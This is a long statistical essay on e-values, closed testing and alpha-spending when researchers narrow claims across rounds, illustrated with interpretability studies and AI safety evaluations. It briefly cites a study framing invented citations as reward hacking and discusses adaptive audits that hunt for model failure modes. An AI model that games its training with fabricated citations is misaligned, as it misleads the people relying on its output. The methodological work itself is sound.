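An ordinary registered test is also a bet. The team pays $1 for a ticket worth $20 if p ≤ 0.05 and nothing otherwise. After a failure it has no money left and can't test anything else, which is the rule in fixed-sequence testing. With alpha-spending, the team buys cheaper tickets that are still worth $20 but have stricter cut-offs. It pays 61 cents for a cut-off of 0.0304, then 15 cents for 0.0076, then 7 cents for the third round, and it never spends more than its dollar in total.

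### What accumulates across narrowing rounds

Suppose the team's three rounds test all 32 layers, then layers 13 to 20, then layer 17, and produce e-values of 3, 4 and 2. Each is well below 20, but their product is 24.

If no layer carries a signal, all three bets were fair and the expected value of the product is at most 1. A product of 24 therefore rejects the global null at the 5% level, so the team can claim that there is a signal somewhere in the 32 layers, even though each round failed on its own.

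The running product doesn't justify claiming a signal at layer 17. Suppose layer 14 has a strong signal and layer 17 has none, so the null for layer 17 is true. The bets on all the layers and on the band were not fair under that null, because layer 14 made both likely to win. Their factors of 3 and 4 could therefore be large because of layer 14 alone. By Shafer's general rule, a large running product is evidence against all the hypotheses being valid together, but not against the last one alone.

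Each null hypothesis therefore has its own product, which includes only the rounds that were fair bets against it. The table shows these products for the rounds just described and for another series with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 60.

| Null hypothesis | Rounds that count | Product for 3, 4, 2 | Product for 0.5, 0.4, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal in any of the 32 layers | 1, 2 and 3 | 24 | 12 |
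| No signal in layers 13 to 20 | 2 and 3 | 8 | 24 |
| No signal at layer 17 | 3 | 2 | 60 |

In the 3, 4, 2 series, the evidence gets weaker as the claim gets narrower. To strengthen the evidence for layer 17, the team would have to bet on it again. If another 1,000 statements gave an e-value of 10, the product for that layer would be 2 × 10 = 20, just enough to pass if the threshold isn't corrected for the other rounds.

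A paper whose title claims an internal signal for truth needs a joint correction, even under Rubin's rule. Multiplying the e-values provides that correction and counts the evidence from failed rounds instead of discarding it, so the product of 24 is useful for such a paper.

### The price of a failed round

In the other series, the broad tests gave e-values of 0.5 and 0.4, and the layer 17 test then gave 60, three times the 20 that a single test needs at the 5% level. A team that treats the last round separately can report a pass. Under closed testing, it must also reject every combined null that contains the null for layer 17. The product for the global null is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12, which is below 20, so layer 17 doesn't pass.

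The e-values from the two failed tests multiply to 0.2, so the last e-value would have to be 100 instead of 20. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, give a general procedure called SeqE-Guard that works the same way for logically unrelated claims. It multiplies the e-values of the claims the researcher wants to make by every e-value below 1 from the other claims. Earlier e-values above 1 don't raise the required e-value. If the broad rounds had produced 3 and 4, the layer 17 claim would have needed an e-value of only 20.

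Under this method, a near miss can therefore leave later claims no harder to establish, while a bad failure makes them much harder. Alpha-spending deducts the same amount from the error budget in both cases. The order of tests also matters. If the team had started with layer 17 and got 60, that claim would have passed immediately, and later failures couldn't have reversed it. This is another reason to start with a narrow claim and then widen it.

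The team can limit its losses by betting less. If it stakes a share λ of its money and keeps the rest, an e-value of E becomes

1 − λ + λE.

If the team stakes half its money in each of the broad rounds, the e-values of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.75 and 0.7. If it then bets everything on layer 17, the product for the global null is 0.75 × 0.7 × 60 = 31.5, and the claim passes. The team has to choose each stake before it sees that round's data. A small stake makes sense for an average over 32 layers because the average is likely to miss a local signal.

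Fischer and Ramdas suggest a default share based on how many earlier e-values were above 1. This default suits long streams of unrelated hypotheses but would work badly here, because it drops to one-sixth after two failures. That reduces an e-value of 60 to about 10.8 and the full product to about 6.9. A team that narrows its claim because it expects the last claim to be the best should bet most in the last round.

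SeqE-Guard can also count true claims without identifying them. In the paper's example, five hypotheses have e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14. The first two multiply to 20, which meets the threshold for concluding that at least one of the nulls is false. The procedure then sets aside the largest value, 5. After the fifth hypothesis, the remaining values multiply to 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 14 = 22.4, so at least two of the five nulls are false, although no single e-value reached 20.

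### When the products are valid

All of these calculations require the team to choose each claim and each bet using only past data, and then to test the claim on fresh data. If the null is true, the e-value then has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) states the matching condition for p-values, which must be valid given the information used to set their cut-offs.

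Reusing data breaks the condition. If the team calculates an e-value for each of 32 layers and keeps the largest, the expected value of that number can be well above 1 even when no layer carries a signal. Multiplying it by other e-values from the same statements makes the error worse. Testing the same model on new statements is not enough to support a claim about models in general, because a quirk of that model can produce a large e-value in every round.

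### Why online closed testing leads to e-values

An online procedure evaluates each claim when the data for that claim come in, without using information about later tests. Fischer and Ramdas prove that any such procedure must use e-values, at least implicitly, unless another procedure does at least as well in every case and better in some. The theorem covers procedures whose conclusions about different sets of claims are consistent with each other.

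Their proof has two main steps. Closed testing needs a test of every combined null, such as "no signal in any of the claims so far". In an open-ended series, new claims can join that null at any time, but the procedure can't withdraw a verdict it has already given. The test of the combined null must therefore keep its chance of *ever* wrongly rejecting below 5%, however many rounds follow, which makes it anytime-valid. Earlier work by Ramdas and others had shown that a test that tracks the money in a series of fair bets can match or beat any anytime-valid test. A procedure built entirely from p-values, like alpha-spending, therefore contains a hidden betting strategy, and a better strategy may improve it.

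The theorem doesn't require the team to multiply its e-values, and it doesn't determine whether the team needs a joint correction. By Rubin's rule, a team that reports only on layer 17 can use the e-value of 60 without correction.

### Claims listed in advance

If the team can list its claims before the first round, it can also use closed testing with e-values to limit the familywise error rate, the chance of any false positive in the set. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) studies this approach for a fixed set of hypotheses. In the e-Holm procedure, which Vovk and Wang proposed in 2021, the e-value for a combined null is the average of the separate e-values instead of their product. The average is valid even if the tests share data.

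With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 60, the average is 20.3, so e-Holm accepts the claim that failed with a product of 12. Hartog and Lei derive a simple formula for the bar. It starts at 20 and adds the shortfall of every e-value below 20, which here gives

20 + 19.5 + 19.6 = 59.1.

With e-Holm, each failure adds at most 20 to the threshold, whereas one very small e-value can bring a product close to zero. But e-Holm can't combine several weak results into a strong one, since values of 3, 4 and 2 average only 3. The team has to choose between e-Holm and multiplying e-values before seeing any results. A typical narrowing team can't simply use e-Holm, because the team picks the band and the layer from plots that didn't exist when it started.

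Closed testing with e-values also lets researchers choose the error level after seeing the data. If a false positive counts as 1 divided by the chosen level, and no false positive counts as 0, the average stays at or below 1. Hartog and Lei show that closed testing with p-values doesn't generally have this property.

Until 2025, closed testing covered the familywise error rate and bounds on the number of true discoveries, but not the false discovery rate. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) extended it to the false discovery rate, and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) merged that work with a parallel paper. They prove that every method for limiting the false discovery rate is a special case of closed testing with e-values. A researcher may accept a set of claims if, for every combined null, the e-value is at least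 20 times the share of accepted claims that would be false under that null.

One of the examples in the 2025 paper has e-values of 60, 39 and 11. To accept all three claims at the 5% level, each value must be at least 6.7, the average of each pair at least 13.3 and the average of all three at least 20. All of these hold. The older e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would need three values of at least 20, or two of at least 30, so it accepts only the first two claims. (The paper says it accepts one, but both 60 and 39 are above 30.)

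The principle also improves Benjamini and Yekutieli's standard method for p-values that depend on one another in unknown ways. On a dataset with 4,919 hypotheses, Xu and colleagues report 677 discoveries at the 5% level, compared with 614 for the original method. For online testing, *e-GAI* (2025) rebuilds alpha-investing on e-values, with versions of LORD and SAFFRON.

None of this makes it easier to accept a single narrow claim, though it helps researchers who accept many claims at once. If the claim about layer 17 is the only one the team accepts, the share of false claims is either 0 or 1, so the condition becomes the same as the one for the familywise error rate.

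### Lower power

E-values usually require more data than a single test with a fixed sample size. With the 10% bets described above, 527 correct answers out of 1,000 give an e-value of only 1.5, although the p-value is 0.047. An e-value of 20 would require 540 correct answers. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% would reach that count about 75% of the time, but would pass the ordinary test 93% of the time.

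Part of the gap comes from waiting until the end. If the team checks its money after every statement and stops once it reaches $20, its power rises to about 85%, and the chance of a false pass rises from about 0.6% to about 4%, which is still within the limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives an exact formula for how far the true error rate falls below 5% in a series of finite length. This could let a team with a known maximum sample size use a threshold below 20.

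Hartog and Lei accept that with fixed sample sizes, the best e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values, and that better ways of combining e-values generally don't make up for this. A team that will run at most three rounds of 1,000 statements each is usually better off with a cut-off of 0.017 per round. E-values are more attractive if the team doesn't know when it will stop or wants to combine evidence for the same claim.

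Converting old p-values into e-values is even less efficient. One valid conversion is 0.5/√p, which turns a p-value of 0.047 into an e-value of 2.3. An e-value of 20 would require a p-value of 0.000625. Chugg and colleagues recommend designing e-values for the problem at hand instead.

### The choice of bet

Different bets can give very different e-values on the same data. If the team had staked 4% of its money on each statement, 527 correct answers would have given an e-value of 3.9. Stakes of 20% would have given 0.00008. No fixed share would have given more than 4.3, while an all-or-nothing bet that paid out only for p ≤ 0.05 would have given 20. Each of these is a valid e-value, provided the team chose the bet before seeing the results. The registration therefore has to specify the bet as well as the claim.

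Chugg and colleagues also warn that a small e-value isn't generally evidence for the null. The team may just have bet badly. A team that stakes too much on its first broad claim can lose nearly all its money even if the claim is true, and under closed testing that loss makes the narrow claim harder to establish.

### Unreported rounds

None of these guarantees holds if the team leaves out rounds. If it drops the e-values of 0.5 and 0.4 from its report, readers see a single e-value of 60 and can't tell that the product is 12. An unreported failure also invalidates an error budget, because the team can present its third round as the first and use a cut-off of 0.0304 instead of 0.0034.

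Starting again with new money has a similar effect. Suppose a team runs ten separate series against the same hypothesis, starting each with $1. Nine end with nothing and one reaches $24. Shafer requires the team to report its total winnings divided by its total stake, which is 24/10 = 2.4, rather than only the successful series, which would look convincing by itself.

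## Narrowing in interpretability experiments

Interpretability researchers can look in unusually many places inside a model, and looking again takes little effort. Even GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that many of them still use, has 156 components joined by 32,491 connections. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP block, which processes each position separately. A researcher can measure any component or connection at any position, so when a claim about the whole model fails, there are still thousands of narrower claims to test. The PRAISE investigators needed years to retest one subgroup of patients, but a new experiment on a language model may take only minutes.

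Lucky results are also hard to recognise here. Scores at neighbouring layers are correlated, so a chance peak tends to have high scores on either side that make it look real. Many studies use the same model in every round, so new prompts don't remove that model's quirks.

### Early layers or late layers

The layer that looks best can depend on settings unrelated to layers. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this kind of dependence for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. The paper studied GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

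Mahale varied seven choices: the method for finding the circuit, the way of disabling everything outside it, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed used to pick the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved.

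Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a statement. Two combinations picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, spread over many components. The next (28.5%) placed it in a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which depends on the settings. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. This figure is fairer for a team that wants to know which layers matter, but it is still high. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information about location, but not much.

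Requiring everyone to use the same metric would lower the 73.2% to 59.4%. Requiring the same sample of prompts would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points, so analysts who share their data would disagree almost as often. A team that narrows its claim to the late layers and retests it on new prompts with the same settings would never learn that another standard metric pointed to the early layers. Registration fixes one combination of settings, but it can't show that other combinations would have given the same result.

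Mahale registered the grid, the program and the thresholds before the main run, so nobody picked the settings to make the disagreement look large. But more than half of the combinations produced no usable circuit, and the failures were uneven, so one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the results instead of 25%. The percentages therefore describe this particular pool of results, for one task in one model.

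Researchers can deal with rival analyses by requiring all of them to pass. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered a prediction that further training would increase invented citations most when the real sources were obscure. An earlier draft reported whichever of two ways of coding the training stage came out significant. Naboulsi puts the resulting error rate at about 9.75%, which is probably too high because the calculation treats the two codings as independent. The final rule required both codings to pass, and neither did (p = 0.12 and p = 0.59). This rule is the intersection-union test again, applied to analyses instead of layers, with the same loss of power.

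### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from untrained neural networks. In one example, the researchers randomized the weights of BERT, a language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they tested whether the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level.

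A correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations, which were individually weak. But a probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance, and that result may not be a fluke. Even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, and the words are a good clue to whether a review is positive. Such a probe would beat chance again on new sentences, but this wouldn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment. Similarly, 55% accuracy at layer 17 is little evidence of what the model has learned if a random network of the same design also reaches 55%.

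*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with those from deliberately broken versions of the system. Researchers can randomise all the weights or just one block, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained model. Each comparison tests a different explanation of the result. Shuffling the labels tests whether it could be due to chance, as in a permutation test, while randomising the weights tests whether it depends on training. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

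As with shuffled labels, a team that narrows its claim can repeat its entire search on each random network to account for having picked the best layer. However, beating a random network is weak evidence for the claim, since a trained model could do so just by representing sentence length.

The article also notes that several incompatible explanations may fit a model equally well, a problem that more data can't solve. For example, a network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. A team that narrows its claim to one of them may pass every test even though that pathway isn't the only mechanism. The article recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

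### A band rule that worked in only some models

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it gives in to a majority. The model correctly completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Several scripted agents then all give the same wrong answer, Rome, and the model sometimes switches to it. Ni and Zou asked whether the model's activations still represented Spain, the unstated intermediate step, when it switched.

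Ni and Zou used two methods, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens, to translate the activations at a layer into a ranking of words. A lens's score is how often the right intermediate step appears in the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated one does, averaged over a band of layers. Their first rule for choosing the band excluded the last layer and kept every other layer where the Jacobian lens scored at least 0.5 when the model answered alone. In the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, this left only layer 62, where both lenses worked equally well, so the experiment could not have tested whether one was better. They then wrote a second rule, which kept layers where the Jacobian lens scored at least 0.3 and beat the logit lens by at least 0.25 when the other agents agreed with the model.

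| Model | Band under the first rule | Band under the second rule | Rule used | Score after giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 | 23–28 | First | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62 | 52–55 | Second | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32, 34–40 | None | First | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17–23 | Second | 0.03 |

The second rule also came with a looser check that the lens could detect a change in the model's assumptions. The original check required a difference of at least 0.30, but Qwen3.6-27B reached 0.28 on the development data. Ni and Zou replaced it with a check based on a ratio, which the model passed, and recorded in the registration that the model would have failed the original check.

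They made all these changes on development data, before collecting each model's test data, and no intermediate step appeared in both sets. Trying several rules first therefore did not raise the error rates when they tested whether the model still represents its original answer's intermediate step. All 15 registered tests that could be run passed. In a check they label exploratory, Ni and Zou allowed for items that shared an intermediate step and applied Holm's method, and all but one of the 15, a test on Llama, still passed.

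The comparison between the lenses is less secure. In two models, the second rule chose layers where the Jacobian lens already had an advantage. Fresh data made the test fair, but because of that rule it shows only that the advantage persists on new facts after the model gives in. In Qwen3.6-27B, both conclusions depend heavily on the choice of band. At layer 62, the score is 0.73 instead of 0.22, but the difference between the lenses is only 0.06, with an interval that includes zero.

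Gemma gives a fairer comparison, because the first rule ignores the logit lens and the registration predicted no advantage. The Jacobian lens scored 0.19 higher, but even this result depends on counting appearances in the top 100. Ni and Zou had planned to use the top 10, but that selected no layers in the first model's development data. When they compared the rankings directly, the logit lens did slightly better. The score is also an average over the band, so it doesn't show how many layers represent the intermediate step. All-resolutions inference could bound that number.

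### Scoring layers that were not the best

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied models that write a plus or minus sign incorrectly partway through a calculation but get everything else right. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers that wrote the sign, froze their predictions for each of five models, and scored those predictions on 2,253 new cases. Twenty-three of the 29 scored predictions passed.

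Agarwal and colleagues had fixed layers 55 and 58 for Gemma-3-27B before the test, but the new data suggested that layers 58 and 60 wrote the sign most strongly. They kept the original layers for the official score, and Gemma got four near-misses. In Qwen-2.5-72B, a predicted pattern was absent at layers 75 and 78 but present at layer 79, and they counted this as a miss. Moving the prediction to layer 79 would have meant testing a claim on the data that had suggested it.

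Agarwal and colleagues blame Gemma's near-misses on the frozen layers, but at least three of the four predictions would probably still have failed at layers 58 and 60. One failed at layer 58, which is in both the frozen pair and this one. Another required at least half of the errors to peak at layer 55 or later. Only 43% of the determinant errors did, and a later cut-off could not have raised that share. The third concerned the order of two group averages, which was also reversed at layers 58 and 60. It is easy to blame a failed prediction on the choice of layer, so readers should check whether the better layer would have changed the result.

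The paper's main text reports Gemma's steering results at layers 58 and 60, where subtracting a "minus" pattern from the activations flipped 39% of the wrongly written minus signs in determinants and 54% in integration by parts. One section says these layers were frozen using the discovery data, but an appendix says they were identified using the held-out data. If the appendix is right, selection bias could have inflated these percentages. Gemma's one confirmed prediction, about steering, has the same number of flips as the held-out part of that run, so it may have the same problem. Selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since random patterns of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs across all the models.

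The study also shows how narrowing a claim can miss a real effect. In Qwen, removing the sign pattern from any one layer made almost no difference on determinants. Removing it from five layers together cut the wrong sign's lead by 2.5 logits (the units of the model's raw scores), more than any of 40 random sets of five layers. Several layers write the same sign, and the rest compensate when one is missing. If a team confirmed an effect across this band of layers and then tested only the best layer, the second test would probably fail, even though the claim about the band was true. This doesn't happen in the same way with probes, because a probe reads the activations without changing them.

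### Keeping 36 candidates in the correction

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, asked whether a model handles "next" and "previous" in the same way for numbers and letters. For each number, Shan subtracted the model's activations when asked for the next number from its activations when asked for the previous one, then added the difference to the activations for a letter. When the model is asked for the letter after *i*, this should push its answer from *j* towards *h*.

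There were 36 candidate claims, one for each combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six changes of operation. On the first part of the data, Shan chose layers 20 and 21 for all the candidates, and five passed. On the second part, with the layers fixed, three passed, but only one of these had passed on the first part. The other four that passed on the first part failed on the second, two because the model no longer answered enough of the basic questions correctly and two because their p-values were too large after Holm's correction.

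The surviving candidate had a p-value of 0.0002, which Holm's method raised to 0.0069. Shan then repeated the experiment for this candidate alone, using different software. Shan kept all 36 candidates in the correction, gave the 35 untested ones a p-value of 1, and reported 0.0071. Correcting for one test would have left the p-value at 0.0002.

That was the right decision, because the repeat did not use independent data. It reproduced every estimate and p-value in the second part exactly, which is good evidence that the software works but no further evidence about the model. The candidate was tested on the same results that had helped pick it out. Under Rubin's rule, a team that tested this candidate on newly sampled prompts and reported only on it could reasonably have used no correction. The larger correction made almost no difference to Shan's result here, but it would have turned a p-value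 of 0.01 into 0.36.

Shan's design therefore controls for the choice of candidate and layers, but the claim still covers only one version of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Shan also kept the plan in a private log instead of a public registry, so outsiders have less evidence of when it was written.

### Choosing a layer because the intervention works there

All these studies had to choose layers somehow, and every method of choosing has a drawback. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examined whether a model explains its answer using the same information that produced the answer. Each question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

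Suppose a researcher wants to change the model's representation of the cue and see whether the explanation changes. If the researcher tries every layer and picks the one where the intervention works best, the finding that it works there is subject to selection bias. The researcher could instead pick the layer where a probe reads the cue most accurately, but the model may not use the cue at that layer. The cue's words are in the prompt, so the activations can contain them without affecting the explanation. A failed intervention at that layer is therefore weak evidence about other layers.

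Eftekharizadeh accepts the second risk. The rule is to fix the layer beforehand using separate data, never to choose it by the outcome of the intervention, and to conclude only "not established" if the test fails. Controlling the error rate doesn't require a rule this strict, because a team could choose the layer by intervention on one set of questions and test it on fresh ones.

But fresh questions don't rule out the possibility that almost any large change to the activations at some layers will alter the output. Such a layer will look best in the first round and pass again in the second, for reasons unrelated to the cue. The test needs a control that goes through the same procedure without the information of interest. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern that predicted the cue very well (R² = 0.95) and had a clearly larger effect than a random pattern with similar geometry. A pattern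 fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it had nothing to do with which option the cue named.

Eftekharizadeh revised the methods during development but analysed each final test set only once, and reports all three methods, including the two that were abandoned. A fourth model, added later, passed on one of its outcome measures. This is weak evidence, because the changes to the model's activations differed in size from those in the control, and because it was the only pass across several models and measures. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and the difference in size without changing the criterion.

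### Certified Interventional Fidelity

A team can sometimes explore one layer more closely without narrowing its claim. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a method for this that also lets researchers check the results as often as they like.

Before starting, the team declares two populations. The first, D, is the population of inputs, such as all sentences of a certain form. The second, Π, is the population of interventions, such as patching one of 32 layers chosen with equal probability. The team also chooses a score between 0 and 1. In activation patching, the score can be the share of the model's normal behaviour that the patch restores:

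(patched result − corrupted result) / (clean result − corrupted result),

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The claim is then about θ, the average score over both populations. This makes it explicit whether the team is talking about all layers, a band or one layer.

The team reports a confidence sequence, which is an interval that it can recalculate after every prompt. The chance that the interval *ever* excludes the true θ is at most 5%, so the team may stop whenever it likes. In the simplest version, the interval after n prompts extends on either side of the average by

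√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²).

This applies the earlier alpha-spending schedule to looks instead of rounds. After 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.070, while a team that looked only once could use 0.030.

A second version uses the betting idea behind e-values. For each possible value of θ, the team starts with $1 and bets against that value. It discards the value if the $1 grows to $20, and the remaining values form the interval. This method gives a narrower interval when the scores vary little. In the GPT-2 experiments, it reduced the margin after 2,000 prompts from about 0.070 to about 0.005.

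Weighting lets the team concentrate its search on suspicious places without narrowing its claim. Suppose the claim is an average over 32 layers, but early results draw the team's attention to layer 17. The team could follow the original plan for 70% of its interventions and use layer 17 for the other 30%. About 32% of the interventions would then be at layer 17, instead of 3%. The team multiplies each score by the intervention's planned probability divided by its actual probability, so scores at layer 17 get a weight of about 0.10 and all others get about 1.43. The weighted average still estimates θ for all 32 layers. The weights can't exceed 1/0.7, which keeps any single result from dominating.

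The weighting didn't save time in Asiaee's experiments on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In a borderline case, sampling that followed earlier failures needed a median of 3,800 runs to certify 90% agreement between the network and a simplified version, while ordinary sampling needed 1,217. To show that a poor simplified version was poor, the medians were 118 and 88. The weighting does let a team that wants to pursue failures still make a valid claim about the original population.

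Asiaee applied the method to GPT-2 small, testing five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads on completing sentences with the right name. On average, the circuits restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the normal behaviour. With the betting version, the 13-head circuit needed 102 prompts to certify that it restored at least 90% and 357 to certify at least 95%. The 3-head circuit needed 110 and 840 prompts for the same thresholds. With the simpler intervals, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 prompts to certify 90%, and 2,000 weren't enough for 95%.

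The basic guarantee covers one quantity chosen in advance. Researchers who scan K components and report the best need a further correction, and Asiaee suggests dividing the 5% by K or using methods that control the false discovery rate. The certification results use a separate 95% sequence for each of the five circuits, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25%. Correcting for five claims would raise the betting threshold from $20 to $100. Because the money grows exponentially when a value is wrong, reaching the higher threshold would take about 50% more prompts, which is practical here. For all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, the threshold would be about $650,000.

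Declaring the populations makes narrowing visible but doesn't correct for it. In the digit network, Asiaee swapped internal values between two images and checked whether a simplified version still gave the same answers. No simplified version could be certified at 90% agreement when each value had a 50% chance of being swapped. At a 10% chance, several could, and one version's agreement rose from 69% to 99%. A team that switched to mild interventions after failing with severe ones would have narrowed its claim, and would still need to report and explain the first result.

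A certified score also doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation. The 3-head and 13-head circuits both passed at 95%, and Mahale found that circuits for the same task in the same model could be almost completely different. The method can measure precisely how well a given circuit performs, but it can't determine whether the team would have found a different circuit with other settings.

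### One model or several

The populations in Asiaee's GPT-2 experiment contain prompts and interventions but only one model, so the certificates apply only to GPT-2 small. Shan's claim has the same limit. Results limited to one model are fine for a company that monitors that model, but they can't support a claim about language models in general.

Agarwal and colleagues asked whether finding the layers that write a sign guarantees that researchers can change the sign there. In Phi-4, more than 95% of the clear errors peaked in the last quarter of the network, but the intervention flipped only about 4% of the wrongly written minus signs. This one failure is enough to refute the guarantee. The success in the other four models is much weaker evidence of how often such interventions work, because the five models were not a random sample.

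To make a positive claim about many models, the team has to decide what stays fixed from one model to the next. A fixed layer number doesn't work, because layer 17 is halfway through one network and near the end of another. The team could instead fix a rule for choosing layers, but neither of the rules in Ni and Zou's table gave a usable band in all four models. Their results therefore support four separate claims, each about one model and a band chosen for it, with scores ranging from 0.85 to almost zero.

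The team with the truth probe could register the rule "use the layer that scores highest on development statements" and apply it to ten new models, with fresh test statements for each. If none of the models had a signal and their results were independent, the chance of three or more passing at the 5% level would be about 1.2%, so three passes would be good evidence that some models have a signal at the chosen layer. The team would have to choose models from different developers, because versions of the same model share much of their training and can share a quirk.

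## Narrowing in evaluations of AI systems

A claim based on an evaluation can be narrowed in the same way as a claim about layers. A company might claim that its model is safe on every category of task, find that it fails on some, and restrict the claim to the categories that passed. The statistics are much the same, but mistakes can do more harm, because people may still use the model for the tasks that the company dropped from its claim.

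### Ten categories

Suppose a company claims that its model gives unsafe replies less than 5% of the time in each of ten categories of harmful request, such as fraud or weapons. The company sends the model 59 requests per category and passes a category only if all 59 replies are safe. A category with a true unsafe rate of 5% would pass 4.8% of the time.

If the true rate of unsafe replies is 1% in every category, the claim is true, but each category passes only 55% of the time, and all ten pass only 0.3% of the time. The company will typically see five or six passes. If it restricts the claim to six categories and tests them on new requests, all six will pass only 2.9% of the time, so it will probably have to narrow the claim again. It could end up claiming safety in one or two categories for a model that is equally safe in all ten. With a larger test of 260 requests per category and an allowance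 of 7 unsafe replies, the error rate for each category would still be 5%, but the original claim would pass about 95% of the time.

Suppose that four of the categories have a true unsafe rate of 5%. With 59 requests each, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the four passes by luck and ends up in the narrower claim. If the company retests the surviving categories on fresh requests and keeps only those that pass again, the chance falls to about 1%.

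### Changing the claim or changing the count

Once six categories have passed, the company can say that the unsafe rate is below 5% in those six. This changes the claim, and readers can see that four categories are missing. Alternatively, the company can keep saying that the model is safe but count only those six categories, and report no unsafe replies to 354 requests. An ordinary calculation would put the unsafe rate below 0.84% with 95% confidence, even if the true rate is 1%. This limit is too low because the company counted only the categories without a failure.

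A company may have good reasons to remove tasks from an evaluation, such as a wrong answer key. But if it checks only the tasks its model failed, it will remove the errors that hurt the model's score and keep the ones that helped. It can avoid this by checking tasks without knowing the results.

A false pass in exploratory work mostly wastes a follow-up experiment, but a false pass in a safety claim may lead the company to stop testing and deploy the model. If people send 100,000 requests a day in a category with a 5% unsafe rate, they get 5,000 unsafe replies. People looking for harmful help will seek out the categories where the model gives it, so the four categories the company dropped from its claim may matter more than the six it kept. The narrower claim protects the public only if the company blocks the other four.

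Stating beforehand what a bad result would look like can make it harder to narrow a claim after a failed test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers publicly preregister examples of evidence that would signal a substantial increase in a model's chemical or biological risk.

### Searching for failures

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite search, in which an auditor looks for a subgroup of inputs on which the model does badly. The auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results. A subgroup is a failure mode if it makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in the experiments) and the model's average score on it is below a threshold q.

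The audit tests two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it means that some sizeable subgroup falls below the threshold. The auditor's null is that the search will settle on failing subgroups within the auditor's budget of m cases, so rejecting it means that the model passes the audit.

The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the model's null, which makes the money an e-value. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that the accuracy in its chosen subgroup is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. The multiplier averages 1 if the true accuracy is 85%, and less than 1 if it is higher. Under the model's null, the average is at most 1 in every sizeable subgroup, so the auditor can switch between subgroups at any time without gaining an unfair advantage. The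 auditor rejects the null at the 5% level when the money reaches $20. In a subgroup with a true accuracy of 60%, this typically takes about 16 cases.

The most powerful version in the experiments adjusts the predicted accuracy as results come in. It also splits the first dollar among bets that start at different times, because an auditor may need time to find a weak subgroup.

A second bet, against the auditor's null, starts at case m, and in this bet correct answers increase the money. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier is pointless. Whatever has happened so far, the auditor could still find a failing subgroup with its remaining cases, so before case m no valid test can have more power than its false positive rate. The audit ends when either bet reaches $20. An auditor can't settle on a failing subgroup if none exists, so the two nulls can't both be true and the tests need no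 joint correction.

A pass shows only that this auditor had not settled on failing subgroups by case m. A weak auditor might never find one. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies the model has no failure mode, but only for an auditor that would eventually find any that exists, and only as the budget grows without limit.

One experiment simulated a model's results on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. The simulated model was weak in chemistry, and the threshold was 85%. An adaptive auditor trained small neural networks to predict which questions the model would get wrong. It detected the weakness more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance, which frequently passed the faulty model. An auditor given the location of the weakness needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the simulated model had no weakness, every method passed it at a high rate.

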